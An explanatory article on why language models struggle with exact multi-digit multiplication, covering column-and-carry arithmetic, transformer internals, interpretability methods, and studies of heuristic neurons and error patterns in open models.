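# How language models attempt multiplication and why exact products break down

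## What an exact product requires

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next small piece of a text from everything before it, and through this training it learns to answer questions, write programs and do some arithmetic. Language models are known to be weak at multiplying whole numbers of several digits. Schoolchildren learn a procedure that always gives the right answer if they follow it carefully, yet a language model that has to produce the digits itself often gets some of them wrong. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?* that users may never notice, because commercial systems often pass larger calculations to a tool. The weakness is odd given that AI has recently solved open research problems in mathematics, several of which the same paper lists.

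When language models get a product wrong, their answers tend to be close to the correct one. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave 62 × 79 as 4858 instead of 4898. Three of the four digits are right, including the last, and the answer is off by less than one percent. Bolton and colleagues tested a smaller related model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 16,991 products of numbers with one to four digits. It got 56.4 percent of them right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1 percent on average. With longer numbers, a wrong answer typically has the right length, the right first digits and often the right last digit, with the mistakes in the middle.

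Multiplication quickly gets harder as the numbers get longer. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested models from the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI families on 10,000 products, presented as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. It scored each problem by multiplying the total number of digits in both operands by the number of nonzero digits. On this measure 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4 = 16, and two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. Accuracy fell sharply as the score rose, often to nearly zero beyond 100. In separate checks the models identified the numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time, so misreading was not the main cause.

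### Columns and carries

Long multiplication reduces the job to products of single digits. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, illustrate their data with 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. Number the digits of each operand from the right, starting at zero: 8331 has a₀ = 1, a₁ = 3, a₂ = 3 and a₃ = 8, and 5015 has b₀ = 5, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 5. A partial product is the product of one digit of the first operand and one digit of the second, aᵢbⱼ. It belongs to decimal place i + j, because aᵢ stands for aᵢ × 10ⁱ and bⱼ for bⱼ × 10ʲ. Four short formulas then produce the whole answer, one column at a time from the right:

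- column sum: sₖ = the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k
- column value: vₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right
- answer digit: cₖ = vₖ mod 10, the last digit of the column value
- next carry: rₖ = vₖ divided by 10, rounded down

The units column has no incoming carry. For 8331 × 5015 the formulas give:

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Incoming carry | Column value | Answer digit | Next carry |
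|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 8×0 + 3×5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer digits, from the bottom row up, spell 41779965.

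Some of these digits are easy to get. Rounding the operands to 8300 and 5000 gives 41,500,000, which is within 0.7 percent of the true product and has the right first two digits. The last digit needs only 1 × 5. Neither shortcut determines the five digits in between. Changing 8331 to 8341 leaves the rounded operands and the units digits the same, but the product becomes 41,830,115. It still begins with 41 and ends in 5, but all five middle digits are different. A system that could estimate size and had memorized the last digits of small products could therefore get the outer digits right for both problems, but it would have no basis for choosing the rest.

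The middle digits of a product can also change when a distant digit of an operand changes slightly. Raising the second operand from 5015 to 5016 increases the product by 8331, to 41,788,296. The answer digits in columns 0 to 4 all change. In columns 0 to 3, the column sums change too, to 6, 19, 21 and 56. The sum in column 4 is still 23, because the units digit of the second operand contributes to none of that column's partial products. The answer digit there changes from 7 to 8 only because the incoming carry is now 5 instead of 4. The higher digits stay the same because column 4's total, now 28 instead of 27, still produces a carry of 2.

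A person multiplying column by column can forget almost all of the earlier calculations. The partial products of columns 0 to 3, each at its proper place value, add up to 5 + 160 + 1,800 + 48,000 = 49,965. The last three digits, 965, are the answer digits already settled in columns 0 to 2, and the remaining 49 is the column value of column 3. For any column k, the sum of everything up to that column equals the settled digits below it plus vₖ × 10ᵏ. So 49 is enough to finish column 3 (write 9) and start column 4 (carry 4), although ten of the sixteen partial products have gone into it. Bai and colleagues therefore use the column value as a marker of whether a model has gathered the information it needs. They say the task has long-range dependencies, meaning that a single digit of the answer depends on information from many or distant places in the text. It remains open whether this dependence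 comes from multiplication itself or from writing the digits in a row.

Carries make multiplication a good deal harder than adding two numbers. When two numbers are added, no column can exceed 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is either 0 or 1. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) show in *The Lookahead Limitation* how this limit rises as more numbers are added, reaching 3 for four numbers. Carries in multiplication can be much larger. Bolton and colleagues give the example of 99 × 99, where the tens column has the sum 162, receives a carry of 8 and passes on a carry of 17. For 9999 × 9999 the largest carry is 35. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), who use the same column formulas in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found carries of up to 30 in their four-digit data. A model estimating a carry in the middle of a long product therefore has to choose among dozens of possible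 values.

An estimate that is off by one makes the answer wrong. In column 3 of the example, the column value is 49. If the incoming carry were 2 instead of 1, the value would be 50. The digit would then be 0 instead of 9, and column 4 would get a carry of 5 instead of 4 and show 8 instead of 7. The result, 41,780,965, has two wrong digits in the middle and differs from the true product by 0.002 percent.

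### Which digit to write first

The school method finds the digits of a product from right to left, and a person working on paper can finish the calculation before reading off the answer. A language model writes its answer from left to right. In a direct answer (one without written intermediate steps or tools), its first digit for 8331 × 5015 has to be the 4, which is the carry out of column 6 and the last digit the school method produces. An estimate of the product's size is often enough to get the first digit, but sometimes a small change in a factor matters. For example, 3333 × 3000 is 9,999,000 and 3334 × 3000 is 10,002,000, so adding 1 to a factor changes the first digit from 9 to 1. A rough estimate is hardly ever enough for the middle digits.

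Baeumel and colleagues studied the same mismatch in addition, where it is easier to isolate. In 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9. The carry from the units column (7 + 5 = 12) raises the tens to 10, which raises the hundreds to 4. They hypothesize that models look only one column ahead and so have to guess whether to carry when the digits in that column add up to 9. They calculated that this rule would get the first digit right in 97.4 percent of cases. Two open models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, reached 97.1 and 94.6 percent when given no worked example. The calculation treats all sums of two digits as equally likely, but 9 is the most common, so with random digits the figure should be about 95 percent. Better evidence for the hypothesis is that both models did well when one column of lookahead was enough and struggled when the tens digits added up to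 9.

Reversing the digits of the answer removes the need to look ahead. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) give two lemmas for addition. An algorithm that outputs the highest digit first needs all the digits of both numbers from the start, whereas one that outputs the lowest digit first needs only two digits and a carry at each step. They trained a small model with 10.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on three-digit sums. With answers in the usual order, its accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85 percent, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it went from failure to perfect addition somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Reversal can backfire for models already trained on a lot of ordinary text, because the reversed format conflicts with what they learned before.

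Reversing the digits helps with multiplication too, but less than with addition. Bai and colleagues reverse both the operands and the answer, so 8331 × 5015 appears as 1338 times 5105 and the answer as 56997714. The model can then start with the units digit, 5, which needs only one partial product, and work upward. However, the carries are not written out. When adding two numbers, this hardly matters, because whether a column produced a carry can be worked out from its two operand digits and its answer digit. In column 3 of the multiplication example, the column sum 48 and the answer digit 9 show only that the incoming carry ended in 1. It could have been 1, 11 or 21, which would make the carry to column 4 either 4, 5 or 6. The carry must be 1 because column 2's sum of 18 is too small to produce a carry of 11. So even in reversed order, a middle digit of a product depends on several columns,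 each with several partial products.

Models don't necessarily learn digits in the order they write them, either. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small models trained to add four three-digit numbers mastered the highest digit first and the lowest last, even when they wrote the answer from lowest digit to highest. A plausible reason is that a rough estimate of the sum predicts the high digits fairly well, so a model can improve on them before it has learned to add exactly.

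### What a transformer does with the digits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in pieces and in layers. The pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words or one or more digits. Bolton and colleagues note that the Qwen models make every digit a separate token, while Llama 3, a model from Meta, treats whole numbers of up to three digits as one token. This difference matters for arithmetic because a model with three-digit tokens must predict up to three digits of the answer at once.

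*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers refines step by step. The list at a given position and layer is the model's internal state there. A final step converts the state at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Every answer token therefore gets its own pass through the same fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential computations the model can do before it has to produce a digit.

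Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which transform the information at each position separately. For the current position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, but no later ones, then brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that both kinds of component add their output to the internal state instead of replacing it, so the state in any layer is the original token's list plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single head contributed to an answer.

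The two digits in a partial product such as a₁b₃ sit at different positions, so attention has to bring them together before the model can multiply them. A middle digit of the answer requires the sum of several partial products, plus a carry that depends on partial products in lower columns. To answer directly, the model has to do all of this in its internal states.

With a chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate results before the answer, and attention can then fetch them like any other token. For 8331 × 5015, the usual steps are the row products, each 8331 times one digit of 5015 at its place value: 41,655, then 83,310, then 0, then 41,655,000. A running total of the rows reaches 124,965 after the second. (This differs from a column value, which sums a single decimal place across all rows, plus a carry.) None of these steps is hard by itself. Satariyan and colleagues found that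 their small model reached 100 percent accuracy with written steps after 13,000 rounds of training. They left the steps out of their main experiments, reasoning that the computation would otherwise appear in the output and leave nothing to discover inside the network. Other researchers train a model with written steps and gradually remove them, hoping that the model will continue to perform them internally. This method is called implicit chain of thought.

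A model can write out the steps of a multiplication and still get the wrong product. Qwen3-8B wrote out a long multiplication for 62 × 79 and got 4858, which is wrong. Both row products, 558 and 4340, were correct, but the model added them incorrectly, even though no column of that addition produces a carry. A reader can easily locate this kind of error by checking each line. When a model gives a wrong answer directly, the text contains only the answer's digits, so finding the fault requires examining the model's internal states.

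### Ways of examining the internal state

A linear probe is a linear formula that researchers fit to a model's internal state to test whether they can read a certain quantity from it. Bai and colleagues, for instance, looked for weights that turn the state at an answer position into the column value. If the formula works, the information is present. However, *Representation in large language models* (2025) cautions that the later layers may be unable to use it, and that a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

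Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in its internal states. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure, which is to run the model on one input and save its internal states, run it on a similar input with one of those states pasted in, and see whether the output shifts towards the first output. Satariyan and colleagues pair products that have different carries into a column but, wherever possible, the same column sum, so that a change in the column's digit points to the carry.

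Fourier features encode a number by its positions on circles of different periods. The position on a circle of period 2 gives only whether the number is odd or even, and the position on a circle of period 5 gives only its remainder after division by 5. Together they determine the number's last digit (7 is the only odd digit with remainder 2). Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, though a linear probe could not always recover the remainder even when the period was visible. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), altering such features inside a Llama model changed its answers to questions about hours, weekdays and months, which is evidence that the model uses them. A circle of period 10 suits the answer digit of a column well because the digits return to 0 after 9, but it omits the carry. Column totals of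 19 and 49 fall on the same point, although the first carries 1 and the second carries 4.

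## How pretrained models answer without written steps

A pretrained model has had general training on text but no special training in arithmetic. Given the prompt "34 × 27 =", it may continue directly with 918. In Llama 3 this answer is a single token, so the model produces it in one pass through its layers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied that pass and concluded that many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. They call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, and concluded that models use it instead of following a procedure like the school method or looking up stored answers.

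### Neurons with simple rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used the four basic operations with operands from 0 to 300 and kept only problems whose answer is a single token, which limits answers to about 1,000 in Llama 3 and 520 in the other two. To find which components affect the answer, they applied activation patching to problems the model got right, replacing the output of one attention head or MLP block at a time with its output on an unrelated problem.

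In Llama 3 8B, only a few attention heads had much effect. Three of them contribute to all four arithmetic operations. One copies the first operand to the last position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second operand. MLP blocks in the later half of the network then use this information to compute an answer. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

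Multiplication needed more attention heads than the other operations did. The researchers held every component outside a selected set at its average output and measured how much of the correct answer's score remained. With six attention heads and all the MLP blocks, at least 96 percent remained for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90 percent. The paper explains what the three general heads do, but not the other 17 heads in the multiplication set.

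The next step was to look at single neurons. A neuron in an MLP block is a number that the block computes from the internal state. The larger this number is, the more strongly the block adds a fixed pattern to the state, and that pattern can raise the scores of particular answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to get the answers right. Some of the neurons for multiplication have rules that are easy to recognize:

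- One is active when the product lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of tokens such as 170, 162 and 156.
- Another is active for multiples of 13. The ten number tokens it raises most, including 364, 585 and 975, are all multiples of 13.
- A third is active when the second operand is below 100 and ends in 1. The tokens it raises have no obvious connection with the answer, so it probably passes information to later layers.

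To classify the neurons, the researchers listed possible rules based on ranges, remainders and digit patterns in either an operand or the result, plus special cases such as two equal operands. If a rule fitted 500 problems, for example, a program took the 500 problems on which a neuron mattered most and counted how many fitted the rule. If at least 60 percent did, the neuron received that rule as a label, and it could receive several. In Llama 3 8B, 91 percent of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation received at least one label.

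Two experiments tested whether these neurons produce the answers. In the first, the researchers switched off all neurons with a given label. Accuracy on problems that fit the label fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other problems. In the second, they used each problem's operands and correct answer to predict which neurons it should depend on, then switched those off. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it far less. The result was similar at every stage of Pythia's training that they checked, which is evidence that the heuristics did not replace some earlier method.

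The heuristics work much better for multiplication in some models than in others. On these small products, GPT-J got 46 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 27 percent, Llama 3 8B 84 percent and Llama 3 70B 99 percent. To see why Llama 3 8B fails on some problems, the researchers compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers across the operations. On average, the failed problems had more matching neurons than the solved ones, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The sample and the difference are small, but they suggest that the failures come from weak or missing signals from existing neurons rather than a shortage of rules.

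### An illustration: 12 × 13

This invented example shows how weak hints can combine. Suppose the prompt "12 × 13 =" activates four rules, and each adds one point to every answer that fits it. Two of the rules, one for the answer's range and one for multiples of 13, come from the neurons described above. The other two are remainder rules of the same general type.

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Even | Multiple of 3 | Multiple of 13 | Points |
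|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 162 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 234 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 169 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single rule identifies 156. The range contains 31 numbers, and 76 positive numbers below 1,000 are multiples of 13. But only 156 satisfies all four rules, so the model outputs 156 without any neuron having multiplied 12 by 13.

However, 156 leads by only one point. If the rule for 13 fails, 156 ties with 150, 162, 168, 174 and 180, and the model might give a wrong answer that is even and about the right size. Real models have many overlapping rules of different strengths, so one failure usually matters less. Some errors do fit this pattern. Bolton and colleagues found that when small Qwen models get a digit wrong in the lower columns, they usually still get its parity right.

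Rules like these soon stop being enough as the products get longer. For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, an estimate within one percent leaves about 836,000 possible answers. Knowing the exact remainders after division by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 would still leave about 28 of them. A few more remainders would determine the answer, but only if all of the remainders were correct.

The answer also no longer fits into one token. Suppose a model writes it in groups of up to three digits and has correctly started with 417. Any next group, from 000 to 999, keeps the answer within one percent of the true product. A good estimate therefore helps the model choose the first group but barely helps with the second. This is one way a model can get the outer digits right and the middle digits wrong, a pattern that also appears in fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models.

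### The same product in symbols, words and code

A model that answers from rules about numbers might use the same rules however the question is phrased. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They presented each calculation as a formula, a word problem and Python code, always with an answer below 1,000.

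The form of the problem made a large difference to accuracy. On 2,520 multiplication problems, the 8-billion-parameter model got 75.4 percent right as formulas, 65.3 percent as word problems and 96.9 percent as code. The smallest model got only 21.0 percent right as formulas but 73.3 percent as code. A wrong answer to a bare formula therefore doesn't prove that the model can't find the product.

Naganna and colleagues searched for important neurons separately in each form. They shortlisted candidates with a fast approximation and ranked them with activation patching. For multiplication in the 8-billion-parameter model, 733 neurons were important in all three forms. Switching off such shared neurons quickly made the answers worse, while switching off random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons active in the later MLP blocks restored most of the performance, though multiplication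 needed more neurons than addition.

They also took products that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. They infer that the failures come from different activity in the same neurons, rather than from different neurons. That is plausible, but these neurons are at the position where the model produces its answer, so copying their activity may just copy the finished answer. The experiment shows that the same neurons deliver the answer in all three forms, but it doesn't show where the model worked out the product.

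The evidence that each neuron keeps the same role is weaker. Only 20.1 percent of the shared multiplication neurons had exactly the same labels in all three forms, though this is well above the 2.4 percent that shuffled labels would give. A looser measure, the average overlap between a neuron's labels in two forms, was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffled labels gave 0.57, so much of the overlap reflects how common the labels are.

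### Larger products and the choice of method

The studies of single neurons use products with at most about three digits. Balter and colleagues tested much larger ones and fitted a curve to each model's accuracy. The table gives the accuracy these curves imply for typed products of two numbers that have the same length and contain no zeros.

| Model | Three digits each | Four digits each | Five digits each |
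|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 86% | 18% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |

Errors at a constant rate per operation would not cause such a steep drop. Balter and colleagues note that if each of N digit operations fails independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Three-digit multiplication has 9 partial products, and four-digit multiplication has 16. If these were the only operations, 90 percent accuracy on three-digit numbers would imply about 83 percent on four-digit ones, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's curve gives 21 percent.

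Models may write out steps before answering, so these figures don't cleanly measure direct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in the original range of problems and began to fail only around products of two ten-digit numbers. It also produced at least ten times as much text as the other models.

A problem's size usually affected accuracy more than whether it came as text, image or sound. The researchers scored each problem's difficulty by multiplying its total digits by its nonzero digits, then compared the scores at which accuracy fell to 50 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that score stayed between 52.6 and 54.0 in every format, including audio. Grok 4.20 was an exception, dropping from 69.9 for typed numerals to 50.8 for images of number words.

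Balter and colleagues also tried to find out which method the models favor. They considered three: working column by column, splitting an operand (47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36), and rounding and then correcting (49 × 51 = 50² − 1). For each method, they wrote short openings of an explanation and measured the probability that two Qwen models assigned to them as continuations of the problem. Openings about splitting an operand were the most probable, both for problems presented as text and for those presented as images.

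This is only weak evidence about how the models calculate. In the 30-billion model, the three methods were almost tied on typed problems. In the 235-billion model, a neutral opening that named no method was more probable than any of them. The favored method matched the one best suited to the problem only 28.5 to 34.0 percent of the time, roughly the rate a model would reach by favoring the same method every time. The researchers caution that the test measures how well an explanation fits as a continuation, not which algorithm the model uses internally. A model could well assign a high probability to a description of one method and use another when it answers directly.

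Training the models to follow one particular method made them worse. Across 432 comparisons for each model, it corrected one answer and spoiled 113 in the smaller model, and corrected four and spoiled 117 in the larger. Training only on the style of worked solutions, without any of the three methods, also did mostly harm, so the damage doesn't prove that the models were already choosing their methods well.

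### Looking for partial products

Finding partial products inside a pretrained model would suggest that it does something closer to long multiplication. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) made the most direct search for them in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 3,023 products of numbers from 0 to 99, all with single-token answers, and analyzed only the problems each model got right. They looked inside each model at the equals sign for the quantities that appear in written arithmetic, including partial products, column sums and carries.

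A probe can read nearly all of these quantities from the model's internal state, but this doesn't show that the model computed them. In 23 × 17 = 391, the partial product in the units column is 3 × 7 = 21. If the state contains only the digits 3 and 7, it will still differ on average from the state for other pairs of digits, and a probe can use that difference to identify 21 even if the model never multiplied them. Similarly, a probe for the carry of 2 can succeed just because the state contains 21.

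Kumar and colleagues therefore added three stricter tests. They checked whether the values of a quantity form a recognizable geometric shape in the model's internal state, whether the evidence for that shape grows when related quantities are removed, and whether erasing the shape changes the score of the correct answer. They applied these tests to combinations of model, layer and quantity, preparing the data in three ways for each. Of the 1,330 combinations for addition and multiplication together, 46 (about 3.5 percent) passed every test.

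The test that removes related quantities was the hardest to pass. In multiplication, 145 of 775 combinations passed it. Carries and answer digits never passed in either addition or multiplication. Partial products, operand digits and column sums sometimes did, and they account for all 46 complete successes. The researchers single out one of these successes, a column sum in addition.

The evidence for partial products in pretrained models is therefore only suggestive. Partial products are readable, and the models may sometimes represent them separately and use them, but no one has shown a pretrained model forming the partial products of a long multiplication and adding them up by column. However, the count of 46 is probably too low. A carry depends entirely on other quantities in the list, so removing those can hide a carry that the model does compute. Quantities that failed this test also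 affected the answer about as often as those that passed (42 percent of the time versus 41 percent).

### Do heuristics rule out an algorithm?

The experiments of Nikankin and colleagues are strong evidence that neurons with simple rules contribute to the answers, but weaker evidence that the model uses no algorithm. A neuron that responds to products between 150 and 180 depends on an estimate of the product, and labeling the neuron describes when it is active, not how the model arrived at that estimate. If an earlier procedure supplied the information and these neurons only converted it into an answer token, switching them off would still ruin the answer. The answer's absence from earlier layers is evidence against a procedure that finishes early, but a linear probe can miss information stored in another form and would not detect a half-finished calculation.

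Some heuristics may be parts of a procedure. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that when models add three-digit numbers, partly separate groups of neurons control the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, the researchers copied the activity of the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, and the answer changed from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, copying activity this way produced exactly the intended answer in 51 percent of cases for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds.

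Baeumel and colleagues then looked at individual neurons in these groups. One that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group, and one that responds to even results was in the units group. An apparent range rule may therefore be a way of handling the hundreds digit. They call this finding preliminary, and they tested only addition and subtraction. Multiplication is harder to divide up in this way because each digit of the result can depend on more digits of the operands. In a sum without carries, the tens digit depends only on the two tens digits above it, but in 34 × 27 it depends on all four digits.

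Nikankin and colleagues' choice of problems also limits what they could find. They point out that their models combine several digits in one token, and that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently. They also used rules that people could recognize in the plots, so a neuron with a less familiar role could be mislabeled or left unlabeled. Seventeen of the attention heads for multiplication have no described role, and one or more of them could combine digits.

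Above all, the numbers were small. Operands could go up to 300, but the product had to fit in a single token. For Llama 3, this meant that at least one operand was 31 or less, since even 32 × 32 is 1,024, which is too large for one token. For GPT-J and Pythia, the limit was 22. With so few problems, a collection of rules can do almost as well as an exact procedure, as Llama 3 70B's 99 percent accuracy shows. The results support the view that these models rely heavily on heuristics for small products. They don't establish how the same models multiply two four-digit numbers, where the answer takes several tokens and each new token depends on those already written.

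## What wrong products look like in small open models

Wrong answers can help show how a model calculates, because different methods fail in different ways. If a model's carry is off by one, the next digit is one too high or too low. If the model relies on remainder rules, its wrong answers should still satisfy some of those rules. In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues looked for such patterns in five small open models: three Qwen models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-E2B.

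Each model received a bare prompt such as "34 × 27 =" and could write at most ten tokens, which left almost no room for written steps. The 16,991 problems include every product of two numbers with one or two digits, plus random samples of larger products, up to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. The 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers make up nearly half the problems, so they strongly affect the overall figures.

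| Model | Answers right | Wrong tens digits that are odd or even as they should be |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Most of the analysis concerns Qwen3.5-2B, whose wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average. It got 66.6 percent of the products of one- and two-digit numbers right, and nearly all of its roughly 3,000 wrong answers (2,920) had a wrong tens digit. It got more than half of the 8,000 larger products wrong, but only about 620 had a wrong tens digit. For two three-digit numbers, the main problem was the hundreds digit, which was wrong in 1,670 of 3,000 products. In both cases the errors were concentrated in the middle column, which has the most partial products.

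Accuracy also fell as more columns produced a carry. No column does in 40 × 22 = 880, while three do in 99 × 55 = 5445. Three-digit by four-digit problems couldn't be compared this way because too few had no carries. Carries may not be the whole reason for the drop, since problems without them need small digits or zeros, which could make them easier in other ways.

### Wrong digits with the right parity

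Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7 percent of them had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. Random errors would keep the parity 44.4 percent of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity (1, 3, 5 and 7 if the correct digit is 9). Bolton and colleagues also calculated the chance rate from the digits the model tends to write, and got almost the same figure for the tens column.

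The units column shows why this second calculation is useful. In that column, 89.8 percent of wrong digits had the right parity, but the chance rate was 79.1 percent. A product is odd only if both operands are odd, so most products end in an even digit. The model also writes mostly even digits there, so even a poor guess will usually have the right parity.

The parity of the tens digit is harder to get right because it depends on the parity of the carry from the units column as well as the parities of the four operand digits. In 34 × 27 = 918, the tens column sums to 3 × 7 + 4 × 2 = 29. The units column, 4 × 7 = 28, adds a carry of 2, which brings the total to 31 and makes the tens digit 1. If the carry were 3, the digit would be 2.

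The pattern also appears in the hundreds column. When the model multiplied two three-digit numbers, it got only 26.5 percent of the products right, but 91 percent of the wrong digits in that column had the same parity as the correct digits. The errors move from the tens to the hundreds as the operands get longer, so this may be better described as an effect of the middle columns, although Bolton and colleagues attribute it to the lower columns.

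Most wrong digits in the highest columns are off by one. The share was 64 percent in the ten-thousands column and 85 percent in the hundred-thousands column, compared with roughly 20 percent for random errors. An error of one always changes whether a digit is odd or even, so few errors in these columns can preserve parity. The figures for these columns rest on less data because only the larger products reach them.

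Bolton and colleagues attribute the off-by-one errors to noise in the carries. A slightly wrong estimate of the whole product would produce the same errors. For example, 592 × 392 is 232,064, and an estimate that is 1.1 percent too low gives about 229,500, with a 2 instead of a 3 in the ten-thousands column. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the carry into a high column depends on the total size of everything below it.

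### A model of carry errors in addition

Bolton and colleagues set out to test whether an explanation of addition errors also works for multiplication. The explanation comes from *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The paper proposes that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down to a whole number. If the estimate is slightly off, it can land on the wrong side of a whole number, making the carry wrong by one.

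They call the exact value of this quantity the carry potential, Φ. With columns numbered from the right, starting at zero, the potential flowing into column k is

Φₖ = sₖ₋₁/10 + sₖ₋₂/100 + … + s₀/10ᵏ,

where each s is a column sum. The true carry is Φₖ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The potential flowing into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1.

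The estimate is the true potential plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of an off-by-one error is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers estimates that fall below the lower whole number, and the second covers those that rise above the higher one. The model should therefore make many errors when Φ is close to a whole number and almost none when it is halfway between two.

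The errors of Qwen3-4B had this shape. The best fit gave σ ≈ 0.05 and an R² of 0.80 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than a flat line at the average error rate). With this much noise, a wrong carry is very unlikely at a potential of 1.51. If the third number in the example were 183 instead of 136, the potential would be 1.98, and the formula would give a 34 percent chance of a wrong carry. That error would most likely make the hundreds digit 7 instead of 6.

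Wen and colleagues also found evidence inside the model for this explanation. They used probes to read the last digit of the column sum and the carry potential from the final layer, then used these readings to correct answers that looked inconsistent. With both readings, 86.7 percent of digits were right. The carry reading was the less reliable of the two, since replacing it with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0 percent, while replacing the column reading with its true value raised it only to 90.5 percent.

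Some larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. They counted an error as a close carry if the first wrong digit was one too high and the column to its right totaled 9, or if the digit was one too low and that column totaled 10. In both cases the carry potential is within 0.1 of a whole number. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers.

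### Why the explanation fails for products

Multiplication also requires adding up columns, so the same formula can be applied with partial products in place of the digits being added. Bolton and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's answers to products of two two-digit numbers. The best fit had σ = 0.13 and an R² of −1.74, meaning that its total squared error was 2.74 times that of a flat line. The model's errors did not cluster where the carry potential was close to a whole number.

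One possible reason is that the carries are much larger, up to 17 in products of two two-digit numbers compared with 2 in sums of three numbers. The noise model assumes the noise is the same size everywhere, which may not hold over such a wide range.

Multiplication also gives a model more ways to get the column sum itself wrong. When adding two numbers, the model only has to sum a few digits in each column, and Wen and colleagues assume that it usually does this correctly. When multiplying, it first has to multiply pairs of digits, and a mistake in one partial product can change the answer digit by any amount, however far the carry potential is from a whole number.

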